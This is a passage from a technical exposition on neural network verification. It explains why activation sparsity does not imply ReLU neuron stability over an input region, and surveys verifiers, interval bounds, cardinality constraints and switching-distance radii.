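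In tests on ten small image classifiers, with 100 images each and a limit of 2,000 seconds, the new encoding solved one to six more problems per network than the standard one. On the problems that each encoding solved, the new encoding's average time was 10 to 34 percent lower.

Their full verifier, LayerABS, also treats each hidden layer in turn as if it were the last, and uses the resulting tight bounds to fix neurons in later layers. On a network with nine layers of 200 neurons, it timed out on 25 images, compared with 47 for the mixed-integer verifier MIPVerify. But a version of LayerABS with the standard encoding timed out on only 26, so almost all of the improvement on this network came from LayerABS's other techniques, including its layer-by-layer bounds, rather than from using fewer binary variables.

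### True stability and provable stability

The encoding's bounds *l* and *u* are computed, and may lie well outside the range that *z* covers. If *l* ≥ 0, the neuron is certainly stable. If *l* < 0 < *u*, the neuron may be unstable, or the bounds may just be loose. The encoding can omit the binary variable only for neurons whose bounds exclude a change of sign, because only those neurons are provably stable.

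The fastest way to compute bounds is interval arithmetic. For the lower bound of a weighted sum, it uses the lowest value of each incoming number with a positive weight and the highest value of each with a negative weight. For the upper bound, it does the reverse. These bounds are exact in the first layer, where the inputs vary independently within their box. In later layers, the incoming numbers depend on the same inputs, but interval arithmetic treats them as independent.

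Xiao and colleagues show the effect with one input *t* between 0 and 1 and two neurons with pre-activations *t* + 2 and 2 − *t*. The first ranges from 2 to 3 and the second from 1 to 2, so both are stably active. Their outputs always add up to 4, but interval arithmetic adds the two minimums and the two maximums, which gives a range from 3 to 5.

If the next neuron takes this sum with a bias of −3.5, its pre-activation is 0.5 on every input, so it is stable. Interval arithmetic gives bounds of −0.5 and 1.5, so the neuron is classified as unstable and the program keeps a binary variable for it, even though its output never changes.

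An improved version of interval arithmetic avoids this particular mistake. Because both earlier neurons are provably active, it can replace their outputs with their formulas:

$$(t + 2) + (2 - t) - 3.5 = 0.5.$$

The terms in *t* cancel. Proving that neurons are active in one layer can thus help prove stability in the next. This is another benefit of active neurons that a count of zeros does not measure. If one of the two neurons had been unstable, its formula would have held on only part of the region, and the method could not have substituted it.

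Xiao and colleagues compared both versions with the tighter bounds of their exact verifier, which solves a linear program for each neuron. The three methods agreed in the first layer of their digit classifiers and differed by less than 2 percent in the second. They differed more in the third layer, which has 100 neurons. The table gives that layer's average number of apparently unstable neurons per image, for ordinary versions of the networks and for versions the researchers trained to have more stable neurons.

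| ε | Network | Linear programs | Improved intervals | Plain intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | ordinary | 31.7 | 43.4 | 70.0 |
| 0.1 | trained for stability | 14.7 | 19.0 | 33.5 |
| 0.2 | ordinary | 37.9 | 48.9 | 69.8 |
| 0.2 | trained for stability | 24.1 | 28.4 | 40.5 |
| 0.3 | ordinary | 40.7 | 46.0 | 48.3 |
| 0.3 | trained for stability | 28.6 | 31.2 | 32.1 |

Plain interval arithmetic overcounted unstable neurons by 12 to 129 percent, and the improved version by 9 to 37 percent. The true excess may be larger, because linear programs also relax the unstable neurons of earlier layers, so some neurons in the third column may be stable too.

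Tighter bounds take longer to compute. Interval arithmetic needs only matrix multiplications, whereas the tighter method solves linear programs for individual neurons. Xiao and colleagues found that using the linear programs made the mixed-integer program slower to build but easier to solve.

Zhong and colleagues prove that deciding whether a ReLU neuron is stable over a region is NP-hard, so no method can be both fast and exact for every network unless P = NP. Suppose someone wants to prove that a network's output is non-negative throughout a region. They can feed that output into one extra ReLU and run the network on a single input from the region. If the output is negative, the property is false. If it is positive, the extra neuron can be stable only by being active everywhere, which is the property to be proved. A fast, exact stability test would therefore also give a fast, exact way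 to verify the property.

A published count of unstable neurons is usually the number of neurons that a particular method failed to prove stable. Two such counts are comparable only if they come from equally tight bounds and regions of the same size.

### Stable on each part of a region

A neuron that is unstable over a region can be stable on each of several parts of it. The simplest split uses the neuron's own boundary, with *z* ≥ 0 on one side and *z* ≤ 0 on the other. This split often makes other neurons stable too.

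The neuron with pre-activation 0.4*x*<sub>0</sub> − 0.5*x*<sub>1</sub> − 0.8 is active only if *x*<sub>0</sub> is at least 0.75 and *x*<sub>1</sub> is at most 0. In its active case, the verifier can therefore shrink the box from [−2, 2] × [−1, 1] to [0.75, 2] × [−1, 0]. Suppose a second neuron has the pre-activation *x*<sub>0</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub> − 0.5. Over the full box, this pre-activation ranges from −3.5 to 2.5, so the neuron is unstable. Over the smaller box, it ranges from 0.25 to 2.5, so the neuron is stably active. The second neuron stays unstable in the first neuron's inactive case, which leaves three cases for the two neurons instead of four.

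Zhou and colleagues use this kind of shrinking to update bounds during the search. For one network with between 800 and 1,600 unstable neurons, computing all bounds from scratch took 10 seconds per subproblem, while updating them for a smaller box took 0.3 seconds. On some benchmarks, their techniques cut the number of subproblems by 96 percent.

A verifier can also split the input box itself instead of splitting on a neuron. This suits networks with few inputs, such as the collision-avoidance networks, which have five. But halving every side of a box in *d* dimensions produces 2<sup>*d*</sup> pieces, which is 32 for five inputs and far too many for the 784 pixels of a digit image. For images, verifiers therefore usually split on neurons.

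VeriStable, a verifier by Duong and colleagues, looks for neurons that become stable during the search. It extends an earlier verifier, NeuralSAT, which treats each neuron's phase as a true-or-false variable and records combinations it has ruled out. At selected points, VeriStable uses the phases chosen so far to try to tighten the bounds of up to 64 undecided neurons. It starts with neurons that have a bound close to zero, since a small improvement may be enough to fix their phase.

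In their four-neuron example, the always-active neuron had initial bounds of −0.16 and 0.9. The verifier proved it stable only after a linear program raised the lower bound to 0.

VeriStable adds three features to NeuralSAT. It can stabilise neurons, explore many branches in parallel, and restart the search with a different order of splits. The researchers tested combinations of these features on 51 hard digit-recognition problems, allowing 900 seconds for each problem.

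| Verifier | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 4 |
| With stabilisation | 6 |
| With parallel search | 14 |
| With parallel search and restarts | 17 |
| With parallel search and stabilisation | 38 |
| With all three | 48 |

Stabilisation alone increased the number of problems solved by only two, but it increased the number by 24 when added to parallel search and by 31 when added to parallel search with restarts. Duong and colleagues explain that fixing neurons makes the search tree narrower, so the parallel search covers more of it at each step. VeriStable fixed a small share of neurons on average, though the share varied widely. It fixed most of them early in the search, when fixing a neuron removes the most later cases.

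The choice of problems probably exaggerates VeriStable's lead over other tools. The researchers discarded every problem that either of two rival verifiers could solve within 200 seconds, and every problem that no verifier solved. On a wider collection of 444 provable properties, which includes these 51, VeriStable proved 440 and α,β-CROWN proved 432. The selection is less of a problem for the comparison between versions of VeriStable, because the 200-second filter used only the two rivals.

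### Fixed phases that are not linear

All of this relies on an active ReLU passing on its pre-activation unchanged. The squared ReLU of Nemotron-H, which *BitSparse* studies, squares it instead. A stably inactive neuron still drops out of the program, as with plain ReLU. But if the neuron is stably active, its output is *z*<sup>2</sup>, which linear conditions cannot express exactly, even with binary variables.

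A verifier can still enclose *z*<sup>2</sup> between straight lines. The line that joins the curve's endpoints at *l* and *u* lies furthest above it halfway between them, by

$$\frac{(u-l)^2}{4}.$$

For *z* between 1 and 3, the gap is 1, whereas a plain ReLU, which is active on this interval, has no gap. Halving the interval reduces the gap to a quarter, and further splits reduce it more, but no finite number of splits removes it. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the general approach, in which the verifier treats affine steps exactly, relaxes everything else and splits the region until the bounds are tight enough.

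To account for this, Zhou and colleagues call a neuron with any activation function stable if its linear upper and lower bounds coincide over the whole interval. For plain ReLU, this is equivalent to staying in one phase. A squared ReLU that stays active over the interval also keeps one phase, but it is not stable under this definition unless its pre-activation is constant.

Gated blocks have a similar problem. A stably inactive ReLU gate makes the neuron's output zero, whatever the up projection's output *v* is. A stably active gate leaves the product *g* · *v*, where *g* is the gate's pre-activation, and this product can be nonlinear. If *g* = *t* + 1 and *v* = *t* − 2, the neuron computes *t*<sup>2</sup> − *t* − 2.

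dReLU applies ReLU to both factors, so the output is zero throughout the region if either factor is stably inactive. The output can also be zero throughout a region where neither factor is stable. For example, the pre-activations *t* − 0.5 and 0.5 − *t* both change sign for *t* between 0 and 1, but they are never positive together. A verifier that bounds the two separately would not detect that the output is always zero.

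When every neuron's phase is fixed, one layer of squared ReLUs computes a quadratic function of its input, and a plain stack of *L* such layers computes a polynomial of degree up to 2<sup>*L*</sup>. Only fixing a neuron as inactive simplifies these networks as much as it does a plain ReLU network.

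## Why zeros at every input do not fix neurons over the region

Suppose that on every input in a region, 99 percent of a layer's neurons output zero. The verifier may still be unable to drop any of the layer's binary variables, because the neurons that output zero can differ from one input to another.

The mistake is a swap of quantifiers. Let *z*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) be the pre-activation of neuron *i*, and let *M* stand for a set that contains at least 99 percent of the neurons. Sparsity throughout the region *X* means

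$$\forall x \in X \;\; \exists M \;\; \forall i \in M: \; z_i(x) \le 0.$$

To fix 99 percent of the neurons as inactive, the verifier needs

$$\exists M \;\; \forall x \in X \;\; \forall i \in M: \; z_i(x) \le 0.$$

"For every *x*, there is an *M*" allows the set *M* to change from input to input, while "there is an *M* such that, for every *x*" requires the same set for all inputs. Similarly, if twelve guards take turns at a gate, eleven are off duty at any moment, but none is off duty all week.

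*Learning Neural Networks with Sparse Activations* (Awasthi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction. It uses "dead sparsity" for the case where some neurons are never active on any input, so deleting them would not change the function. The sparsity of trained transformers is mostly "dynamic", with a different small set of active neurons for each input, and the paper gives this as a main reason why it is hard to exploit.

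### The union of the active sets minus their intersection

Write *A*(*x*) for the active set of input *x*. The union of these sets over the region contains every neuron that is active on at least one input, and their intersection contains every neuron that is active on all of them. A neuron in the union but outside the intersection is active on some input and inactive on another. The set of unstable neurons is therefore

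$$U = \bigcup_{x \in X} A(x) \;\setminus\; \bigcap_{x \in X} A(x).$$

The one exception is a neuron whose pre-activation falls to exactly zero somewhere but never below. The formula classifies it as unstable, although it is stably active.

Sparsity limits the size of each *A*(*x*), while the size of *U* depends on how much these sets differ across inputs. Suppose five of 100 neurons are active on each input. If they are always the same five, no neuron is unstable. If there are twenty inputs where no two active sets share a neuron, all 100 are unstable.

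The Hamming distance between the activation patterns of two inputs *x* and *y* is the number of neurons in different phases, |*A*(*x*)| + |*A*(*y*)| − 2|*A*(*x*) ∩ *A*(*y*)|. In *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) use this distance to decide which images to verify together, because a neuron in different phases on two images must be unstable over any region that contains both. Grouping images with similar patterns made verification 2.3 times faster on average than verifying them one by one. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen add that the pattern of a single image doesn't reveal which neurons are unstable in the box around it.

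*Resting Neurons, Active Insights* says that as sparsity rises in language models, different inputs tend to activate sets of neurons that overlap less.

*Resting Neurons, Active Insights* (2025) treats this as a defect because inputs no longer share reference points. It adds a small set of learned activations that are the same for every input.

The gap reappears when a region consists of many smaller ones. In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) took image classifiers with seven layers of 200 neurons and generated 1,000 small regions around each image, each allowing changes to between 1 and 30 pixels. They then computed the share of neurons that were provably stable in a given percentage of these regions, up to 100%. In most cases the share in the first layer dropped quickly as the percentage rose, so different regions had different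 unstable neurons. The drop was much smaller in later layers.

If a neuron is unstable in any of the small regions, it is also unstable in a region that covers them all. The larger region can have other unstable neurons too, since a neuron may be stably active in one small region and stably inactive in another, though Das and colleagues observed no such case.

### One hundred neurons, at most one of them active

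In an extreme case, the region contains every list of 100 non-negative numbers that sum to 1, and neuron *i* computes ReLU(*x*<sub>i</sub> − 0.5). If the numbers are the vote shares of 100 candidates, neuron *i* is active when candidate *i* has an absolute majority.

Two candidates can't both have more than half of the votes, so at most one neuron is active at any point. Sparsity is therefore at least 99 percent everywhere, and it is 100 percent wherever nobody has a majority, for example when every share is 0.01. But any candidate could win all the votes or none, so each pre-activation ranges from −0.5 to 0.5 and all 100 neurons are unstable. In the formula, the union of the active sets contains all 100 neurons and the intersection is empty. The standard encoding needs 100 binary variables, one for every neuron, despite the sparsity.

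Other pre-activations on the same region give the remaining combinations:

| | No neuron unstable | All 100 neurons unstable |
|---|---|---|
| At least 99% zeros at every point | *x*<sub>i</sub> − 2 (from −2 to −1) | *x*<sub>i</sub> − 0.5 (from −0.5 to 0.5) |
| At most 1% zeros at every point | *x*<sub>i</sub> + 1 (from 1 to 2) | 0.9 − *x*<sub>i</sub> (from −0.1 to 0.9) |

Stability does not imply sparsity either. In the layer with *x*<sub>i</sub> + 1, every neuron is stable because the biases keep them all active. In the layer with 0.9 − *x*<sub>i</sub>, a neuron outputs zero only if its candidate has at least 90 percent of the votes, which can be true of at most one candidate, so the layer is almost fully active at every point, yet none of its neurons is stable.

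Someone might object that verifiers usually work on boxes, where the inputs vary independently and don't have to sum to 1. A network that Awasthi and colleagues describe answers this. It looks up one of several stored bits. In its version with four bits, it has two address inputs, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, and four data inputs, all equal to −1 or 1. Each of the four possible addresses (α<sub>1</sub>, α<sub>2</sub>) has its own neuron, with the pre-activation

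$$\alpha_1 x_1 + \alpha_2 x_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}y_\alpha - 1.5,$$

where *y*<sub>α</sub> is the data input stored at that address. If the address matches, the pre-activation is 1 or 0, depending on the bit. If it doesn't match, the pre-activation is at most −1. So at most one neuron is active, yet removing any of the four would change the function.

The limit of one active neuron also holds if every input may take any value between −1 and 1. A neuron can then be active only if its sum α<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + α<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> exceeds 1, so two neurons can be active together only if their sums total more than 2. Any two addresses differ in at least one sign, so at least one input cancels when the sums are added, leaving a total of at most 2. All four neurons are unstable on this box, with pre-activations from −4 to 1. The same argument works for longer addresses. With ten address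 inputs there are 1,024 neurons, all unstable, and at most one is active at any point in the box.

### What a count of zeros does limit

Let *Z*(*x*) be the number of neurons that output zero on input *x*. A stably inactive neuron outputs zero on every input, so it is among the *Z*(*x*) zeros wherever one looks. A stably active neuron is among the *N* − *Z*(*x*) non-zeros, unless its pre-activation happens to be exactly zero there. Leaving that case aside, every point of the region gives two limits:

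$$\#\text{stably inactive} \le Z(x), \qquad \#\text{stably active} \le N - Z(x).$$

If a layer has 5,632 neurons and 911 are active on some input, then over any region containing that input, at most 4,721 neurons can be stably inactive and at most 911 can be stably active. So in a very sparse layer, nearly all neurons can be stable only by being inactive throughout the region.

The two limits add up to *N*, so one point says nothing about the number of unstable neurons. Two points can say more. Applying the first limit where zeros are fewest and the second where they are most numerous gives

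$$|U| \ge \max_{x \in X} Z(x) - \min_{x \in X} Z(x).$$

If 30 neurons are active on one input and 300 on another, at least 270 are unstable over any region that contains both. Differences this large occur between tokens in the sparse language model of Cetin and colleagues.

This inequality can prove that neurons are unstable but never that they are stable. A constant number of zeros across inputs doesn't prove stability either. If the only input is a number *t* between 0 and 1, the neurons with pre-activations *t* − 0.5 and 0.5 − *t* are both unstable, although exactly one is active at every *t* except 0.5. High sparsity is also compatible with any number of unstable neurons. In the voting example, if *m* neurons compute ReLU(*x*<sub>i</sub> − 0.5) and the others compute ReLU(*x*<sub>i</sub> − 2), sparsity is at least 99 percent everywhere and exactly *m* neurons are unstable, for any *m*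 from 0 to 100.

### If at most *K* neurons can ever be active

A defender of sparsity can reply that the number of unstable neurons is the wrong thing to count. One hundred unstable neurons have 2<sup>100</sup> conceivable patterns, about 10<sup>30</sup>, but in the voting example only 101 of them occur: one with no active neuron and one for each possible winner. A program could check 101 cases in no time. In general, if someone has proved that at most *K* of *N* neurons are active at every point of the region, the number of patterns is at most

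$$\sum_{k=0}^{K} \binom{N}{k}.$$

For *N* = 100 and *K* = 5, there are 79,375,496 patterns with at most *K* active neurons. All of them occur if the neurons compute ReLU(*x*<sub>i</sub> − 1/6), because up to five candidates can each have more than a sixth of the votes. Checking this many takes a lot of work, but checking all 2<sup>100</sup> patterns is infeasible.

The limit also reduces the number of possible patterns in the next layer. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, prove that within one activation pattern, a layer's output varies in no more dimensions than the layer has active neurons. With one active neuron, the output moves along a line, which 100 neurons in the next layer can cut into at most 101 pieces. With no active neuron, the output is constant, so the next layer has only one pattern. If the first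 of two 100-neuron layers never has more than one active neuron, the two layers together have at most 1 + 100 × 101 = 10,101 patterns, however many neurons are active in the second.

The reply is correct about a proved limit on the number of active neurons, but average sparsity doesn't provide one. If an average of 30 out of 5,632 neurons are active, at most a tenth of the inputs can have 300 or more active, but any one of those inputs could have every neuron active. If that happened on one input in a thousand, it would add less than six to the mean. The region also contains inputs that aren't in any dataset.

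Awasthi and colleagues' definition requires that at most *k* neurons are active on every input the data distribution can produce. They prove that networks with this limit are easier to learn in some settings. They work with inputs of −1 and 1 because they expect that continuous inputs would make it harder for a network to meet the limit and still compute useful functions. With normally distributed inputs, they think the biases would probably have to be very large to keep the number of active neurons at one.

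A limit on how many neurons are active at once can also depend on exact weights. Two first-layer neurons with exactly opposite weights, such as *t* − 0.5 and 0.5 − *t*, may never be active together. *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* (2026) shows that in networks with two or more inputs, an arbitrarily small change to the weights can make both active at some input. That input may be far outside the region of interest, so the limit could still hold on a bounded region, but someone would have to prove it. The direct way to prove it is to maximise the sum of the neurons' binary variables over the region, which is itself a mixed-integer program with one binary variable per unstable neuron.

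A method that needs less computation uses a limit on how many neurons can be active in one layer to limit how many can be active in the next. Serra and Ramalingam (2018), in *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks*, observe that a neuron with a bias of zero or less can be active only if some active neuron in the previous layer feeds it through a positive weight. If few neurons are active in one layer, this may keep some in the next layer inactive. With dense weights, the effect shrinks quickly as the number of active neurons grows. If each weight is positive with probability one half, then on average only one in 32 neurons in the next layer has no positive weight from any of five active neurons.

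Serra and Ramalingam used such arguments to bound the number of active neurons and, separately, the number of unstable ones. They then tightened an earlier upper bound on the number of linear pieces in digit classifiers with 22 neurons split across two hidden layers. The new bound closed 98 percent of the gap between the earlier bound and the true number when the second layer had a single neuron, but none of the gap when each layer had 11.

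Nor does a small number of patterns require sparsity. For one input *t* between 0 and 1, let 100 neurons have the pre-activations *t* − 1/101, *t* − 2/101 and so on up to *t* − 100/101. All of them are unstable and there are again only 101 patterns, although sparsity runs from 100 percent at *t* = 0 down to zero at *t* = 1. The cause is the single input dimension. With *n* inputs and one hidden layer of *N* neurons, the number of patterns is at most

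$$\sum_{k=0}^{n} \binom{N}{k}.$$

This is the same sum as before, with the input dimension in place of *K*. With three input dimensions and 32 neurons, there are at most 5,489 patterns instead of about 4.3 billion.

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, extend this to deep networks with random weights. Under mild conditions, the average number of patterns per unit of volume in a large enough cube is at most (*TN*)<sup>*n*</sup>/*n*!, where *N* now counts all neurons and *T* is a constant that depends on the distribution of weights and biases. They also counted patterns on flat two-dimensional slices through the input space of digit classifiers. The count was about *N*<sup>2</sup>/2 at the start of training, which is 1,800 for 60 neurons, and changed little during training. These results don't depend on sparsity, but they are of little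 use for images, because the bound is again 2<sup>*N*</sup> when there are more inputs than neurons.

### Cardinality constraints in a verifier

A verifier that stores only bounds for single neurons cannot use even a proved limit such as "at most one neuron is active", because that limit applies to the neurons jointly. Its bounds can fix each binary variable *q*<sub>i</sub> at 0, fix it at 1 or leave it free, independently of the others. If every neuron switches somewhere in the region, the bounds must leave every variable free, which allows all 2<sup>100</sup> combinations.

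The loss carries over to the next layer. In the voting example, each output lies between 0 and 0.5, so interval arithmetic puts the sum of the 100 outputs between 0 and 50, although the true maximum is 0.5. A linear program gives a tighter bound because it also includes the constraint that the shares sum to 1. Its upper bound for each neuron is *a*<sub>i</sub> ≤ *x*<sub>i</sub>/2, and adding these 100 inequalities bounds the sum by exactly 0.5.

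On a box there is no such equation to rely on. For the lookup network with four neurons, the upper line is *a* ≤ (*z* + 4)/5. When both address inputs are 0 and all data inputs are 1, every pre-activation is −1 and the relaxed program allows each neuron an output of 0.6. The sum can then reach 2.4, while its true maximum is 1. One additional inequality corrects this:

$$q_1 + q_2 + q_3 + q_4 \le 1.$$

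The upper bound of each pre-activation is 1, so the encoding already contains *a*<sub>i</sub> ≤ *q*<sub>i</sub>. The sum of the outputs can therefore no longer exceed 1. An inequality of this kind, which limits how many variables may equal 1, is called a cardinality constraint.

Verifiers can already use such inequalities, but finding valid ones is difficult. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) explains that relaxations which treat ReLU neurons individually can't exceed a certain precision, and adds constraints on several neurons at once. The method in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) accepts arbitrary linear inequalities over the binary variables, so a proved limit of *K* could be added as a single inequality.

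Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, derive cutting planes from the branch-and-bound search. If the verifier proves the property for the case where neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive, it adds the inequality *q*<sub>1</sub> + *q*<sub>3</sub> ≥ 1, which excludes that case from the rest of the search. The two neurons may still be inactive together on some inputs, but none of those inputs is a counterexample. The method also tries to drop neurons from an inequality, since a shorter one excludes more cases.

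Inequalities like these are an inefficient way to express a cardinality constraint. Ruling out every pair among 100 neurons takes 4,950 of them, each of the form *q*<sub>i</sub> + *q*<sub>j</sub> ≤ 1. In the relaxed program, setting every variable to one half satisfies them all and gives a total of 50, whereas the single cardinality constraint limits the total to 1. A limit of five would require ruling out every set of six neurons, which takes about 1.2 billion inequalities.

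Davis and Wu (2026), in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, work out how neurons' phases depend on one another before using that information in the search. Their method fixes each unstable neuron first as active and then as inactive, tightens the bounds in each case, and records which other neurons this forces to be active or inactive. Adding the method to two leading verifiers let them prove up to 34 percent more properties.

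In the voting example, this would recover the whole limit of one active neuron, provided the bounds account for the sum. Fixing one neuron as active means that its candidate has at least half of the votes, which makes the other 99 neurons inactive. A verifier that branches on one neuron after another would then finish after at most 101 cases, even without the limit as an input. If the threshold were one sixth, the method would record nothing, because a candidate with just over a sixth of the votes leaves enough for any other candidate to pass the threshold. The remaining 95 neurons are forced to be inactive only when five are active.

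## How far a zero neuron is from switching on

A ReLU neuron outputs zero whether its pre-activation is −0.01 or −20, so only the pre-activation distinguishes the two cases. At −0.01, an imperceptible change to the input may switch the neuron on, while at −20 it may stay inactive throughout the region.

A neuron's switching distance is how far the input must move to switch the neuron on or off. It depends on the norm used to measure it, and it has an exact formula for neurons in the first layer.

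### The stability condition in the first layer

Let *z* = *w*·*x* + *b* be a neuron's pre-activation on the input *x*. In the first layer this is an affine function of the input, so the earlier formula for minimising such a function over the ε-box applies. The pre-activation ranges from *z* − ε‖*w*‖<sub>1</sub> to *z* + ε‖*w*‖<sub>1</sub>, where ‖*w*‖<sub>1</sub> is the sum of the absolute weights. The neuron is stable exactly when

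$$|w \cdot x + b| \ge \epsilon \|w\|_1,$$

and its switching distance in the maximum norm is |*w*·*x* + *b*|/‖*w*‖<sub>1</sub>.

The Euclidean norm measures straight-line distance, so the region is a ball instead of a box. The pre-activation then changes most when the input moves along *w* or directly against it, and the condition becomes

$$|w \cdot x + b| \ge \epsilon \|w\|_2.$$

Both conditions are cases of a general rule that Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein derive from Hölder's inequality in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018). If we measure the input's movement in the *p*-norm, the switching distance is |*w*·*x* + *b*|/‖*w*‖<sub>q</sub>, where 1/*p* + 1/*q* = 1.

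### One neuron with 784 inputs

For example, a first-layer neuron might take all 784 pixels of a digit image as input, with every weight either 0.05 or −0.05, and have a pre-activation of −2 on that image. The absolute weights sum to 784 × 0.05 = 39.2, so if each pixel can change by up to ε = 0.1, the pre-activation can move by 3.92 in either direction. Its range over the box is [−5.92, 1.92]. The neuron outputs zero on the image itself, but it is unstable because this range includes both negative and positive values.

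The neuron's switching distance is 2/39.2, or about 0.051. With ε = 0.05 it would be only just stable, since its highest pre-activation would be −0.04.

The range assumes that every pixel can become both brighter and darker by 0.1. If the region also keeps brightness between 0 and 1, a black pixel can only become brighter and a white one can only become darker. Suppose an image is purely black and white, and this limit prevents half of its pixels from changing in the direction that raises the neuron's input. The largest increase is then 1.96 instead of 3.92, so the neuron is stable at ε = 0.1 after all.

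The same weights have a Euclidean norm of 0.05 × √784 = 1.4. Over a Euclidean ball of radius 0.1, the pre-activation ranges only from −2.14 to −1.86, so the neuron is stable. But this ball is much smaller than the box, whose corners are 2.8 away from the image.

This neuron's pre-activation can change a lot within the box because its weight is spread over so many pixels. A neuron with a single nonzero weight of 1.4 has a weight vector of the same Euclidean length, but its pre-activation changes by only 0.14 over the box. Weight sparsity can therefore make a neuron more stable in the maximum norm, even if the neuron doesn't output zero more often.

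### A model with normally distributed pre-activations

A simple model shows how sparsity and stability can be correlated without one implying the other. Suppose a layer's pre-activations on one input follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the region lets each of them move up or down by as much as *r*σ. A neuron is then unstable if its pre-activation lies within *r*σ of zero. For 95 percent of the pre-activations to be negative, the mean must be −1.645σ, which makes the unstable share

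$$\Phi(1.645 + r) - \Phi(1.645 - r),$$

where Φ(*u*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *u*. The table gives the percentage of unstable neurons for three levels of sparsity.

| Zeros on the input | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38% | 68% | 95% |
| 95% | 11% | 26% | 64% |
| 99% | 3% | 9% | 37% |

For any *r*, the layers with more zeros have fewer unstable neurons, because a lower mean leaves fewer pre-activations close to zero. But a layer with 95 percent zeros and *r* = 2 has more unstable neurons than one with 50 percent zeros and *r* = 0.5, so the share of zeros alone doesn't determine how many neurons are unstable. For the 784-input neuron, the shift of 3.92 would give *r* = 1.96 if σ were 2.

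The model is also symmetric, so a layer with 5 percent zeros has the same share of unstable neurons as one with 95 percent. Its pre-activations lie as far from zero on the positive side as the other layer's do on the negative side.

All of this assumes that the distribution is normal, that the region moves every neuron by the same amount, and that *r* stays the same as the share of zeros grows. Real layers may violate each of these assumptions. Neurons with larger weights move further, and training that produces more zeros may change the weights and therefore *r*.

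The shape of the pre-activation distribution matters most. Two layers could each have 95 percent zeros but differ in how many neurons are unstable. If the pre-activations were −0.1 for the zero neurons and 0.1 for the rest, an input region that could move each by 0.2 in either direction would make every neuron unstable. If the values were −1 and 1, the same movement would make none unstable.

### Switching distances in deeper layers

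As long as no neuron in the earlier layers switches, a deeper neuron's pre-activation is still an affine function of the network's input, *V*·*x* + *a*. Croce and colleagues note that one pass through the network is enough to compute *V* and *a*. The first-layer formula then gives a candidate switching distance, |*V*·*x* + *a*|/‖*V*‖<sub>q</sub>.

The smallest of these values over all neurons is reliable, because no neuron can switch before the input has moved that far. It is the distance from *x* to the edge of its linear region, the inputs around *x* on which the network stays affine. The larger values may be wrong, because another neuron may switch first and change *V*.

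For example, suppose the input is a number *t* and a second-layer neuron has the pre-activation 1 − 4 max(0, *t* − 0.5). At *t* = 0 the first-layer neuron is inactive, so *V* = 0 and the formula gives an infinite distance. But as *t* increases, the first-layer neuron switches on at *t* = 0.5 and the second-layer neuron switches off at *t* = 0.75.

Croce and colleagues found that the linear regions of normally trained networks are too small for useful guarantees. One neuron with a pre-activation close to zero is enough to put the edge of the region close to *x*, even if all the other neurons are far from switching.

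### The sparse local radius

Muthukumar and Sulam (2022), in *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors*, avoid this problem by leaving the neurons near zero out of the calculation. They choose a set *I* of neurons that are inactive on *x* and ask how far the input can move before any neuron in that set could switch on. For a single layer, this sparse local radius is

$$r = \min_{i \in I} \frac{|w_i \cdot x + b_i|}{\|w_i\|_2}.$$

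The proof takes one line. Every neuron in *I* is inactive and at least *r* away from switching, so its pre-activation is at most −*r*‖*w*<sub>i</sub>‖<sub>2</sub>. If the input moves by δ with ‖δ‖<sub>2</sub> ≤ *r*, the pre-activation rises by at most ‖*w*<sub>i</sub>‖<sub>2</sub>‖δ‖<sub>2</sub>, which is no more than *r*‖*w*<sub>i</sub>‖<sub>2</sub>. The new value is therefore at most

$$-r\|w_i\|_2 + r\|w_i\|_2 = 0,$$

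and the neuron stays inactive. For other norms, the same argument works with the matching norm of the weights, which is ‖*w*<sub>i</sub>‖<sub>1</sub> for a box.

Suppose a layer has five inactive neurons with switching distances of 3.0, 2.2, 1.4, 0.6 and 0.01. Keeping all five in *I* gives a radius of 0.01. Removing the last one raises the radius to 0.6, and keeping just the first three raises it to 1.4. Adding neurons in this order shrinks the radius because each new neuron is closer to switching than those already in the set.

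In the first layer, the largest set with a radius of at least ε contains exactly the neurons that are stably inactive over the Euclidean ball of radius ε. A count of zeros would include all five neurons in the example, but only three are stably inactive over the ball of radius 1.

The sparse local radius does not account for active neurons, even those far from switching off. A verifier can fix the state of those neurons too, so the radius can understate how much of the layer is stable.

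Within the radius, the network computes the same outputs as a smaller one without the neurons in *I*. The remaining neurons may still switch on or off, so the smaller network is not necessarily affine there. Zhong and colleagues reduce networks in a similar way, but their method also merges stably active neurons.

### Combining radii across layers

For later layers, Muthukumar and Sulam need to know how far a layer's outputs can move when the network's input moves. They use the operator norm of the weight matrix, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The neurons in *I* keep their output at zero, so the calculation can leave out their rows in this matrix and their columns in the next layer's matrix.

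Let *L*<sub>k</sub> be the operator norm of layer *k*'s reduced matrix and *r*<sub>k</sub> the radius of the chosen set in that layer. A movement of size *d* in the input becomes at most *L*<sub>1</sub>*d* after the first layer and *L*<sub>1</sub>*L*<sub>2</sub>*d* after the second. All the chosen sets therefore stay inactive if *d* is at most

$$\min\left(r_1,\; \frac{r_2}{L_1},\; \frac{r_3}{L_1L_2},\; \dots\right).$$

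Keeping more neurons inactive in the first layer lowers *r*<sub>1</sub>, but it also removes rows from the matrix, which can lower *L*<sub>1</sub> and so leave more room for the later layers. Only neurons that are far enough below zero provide this benefit of sparsity.

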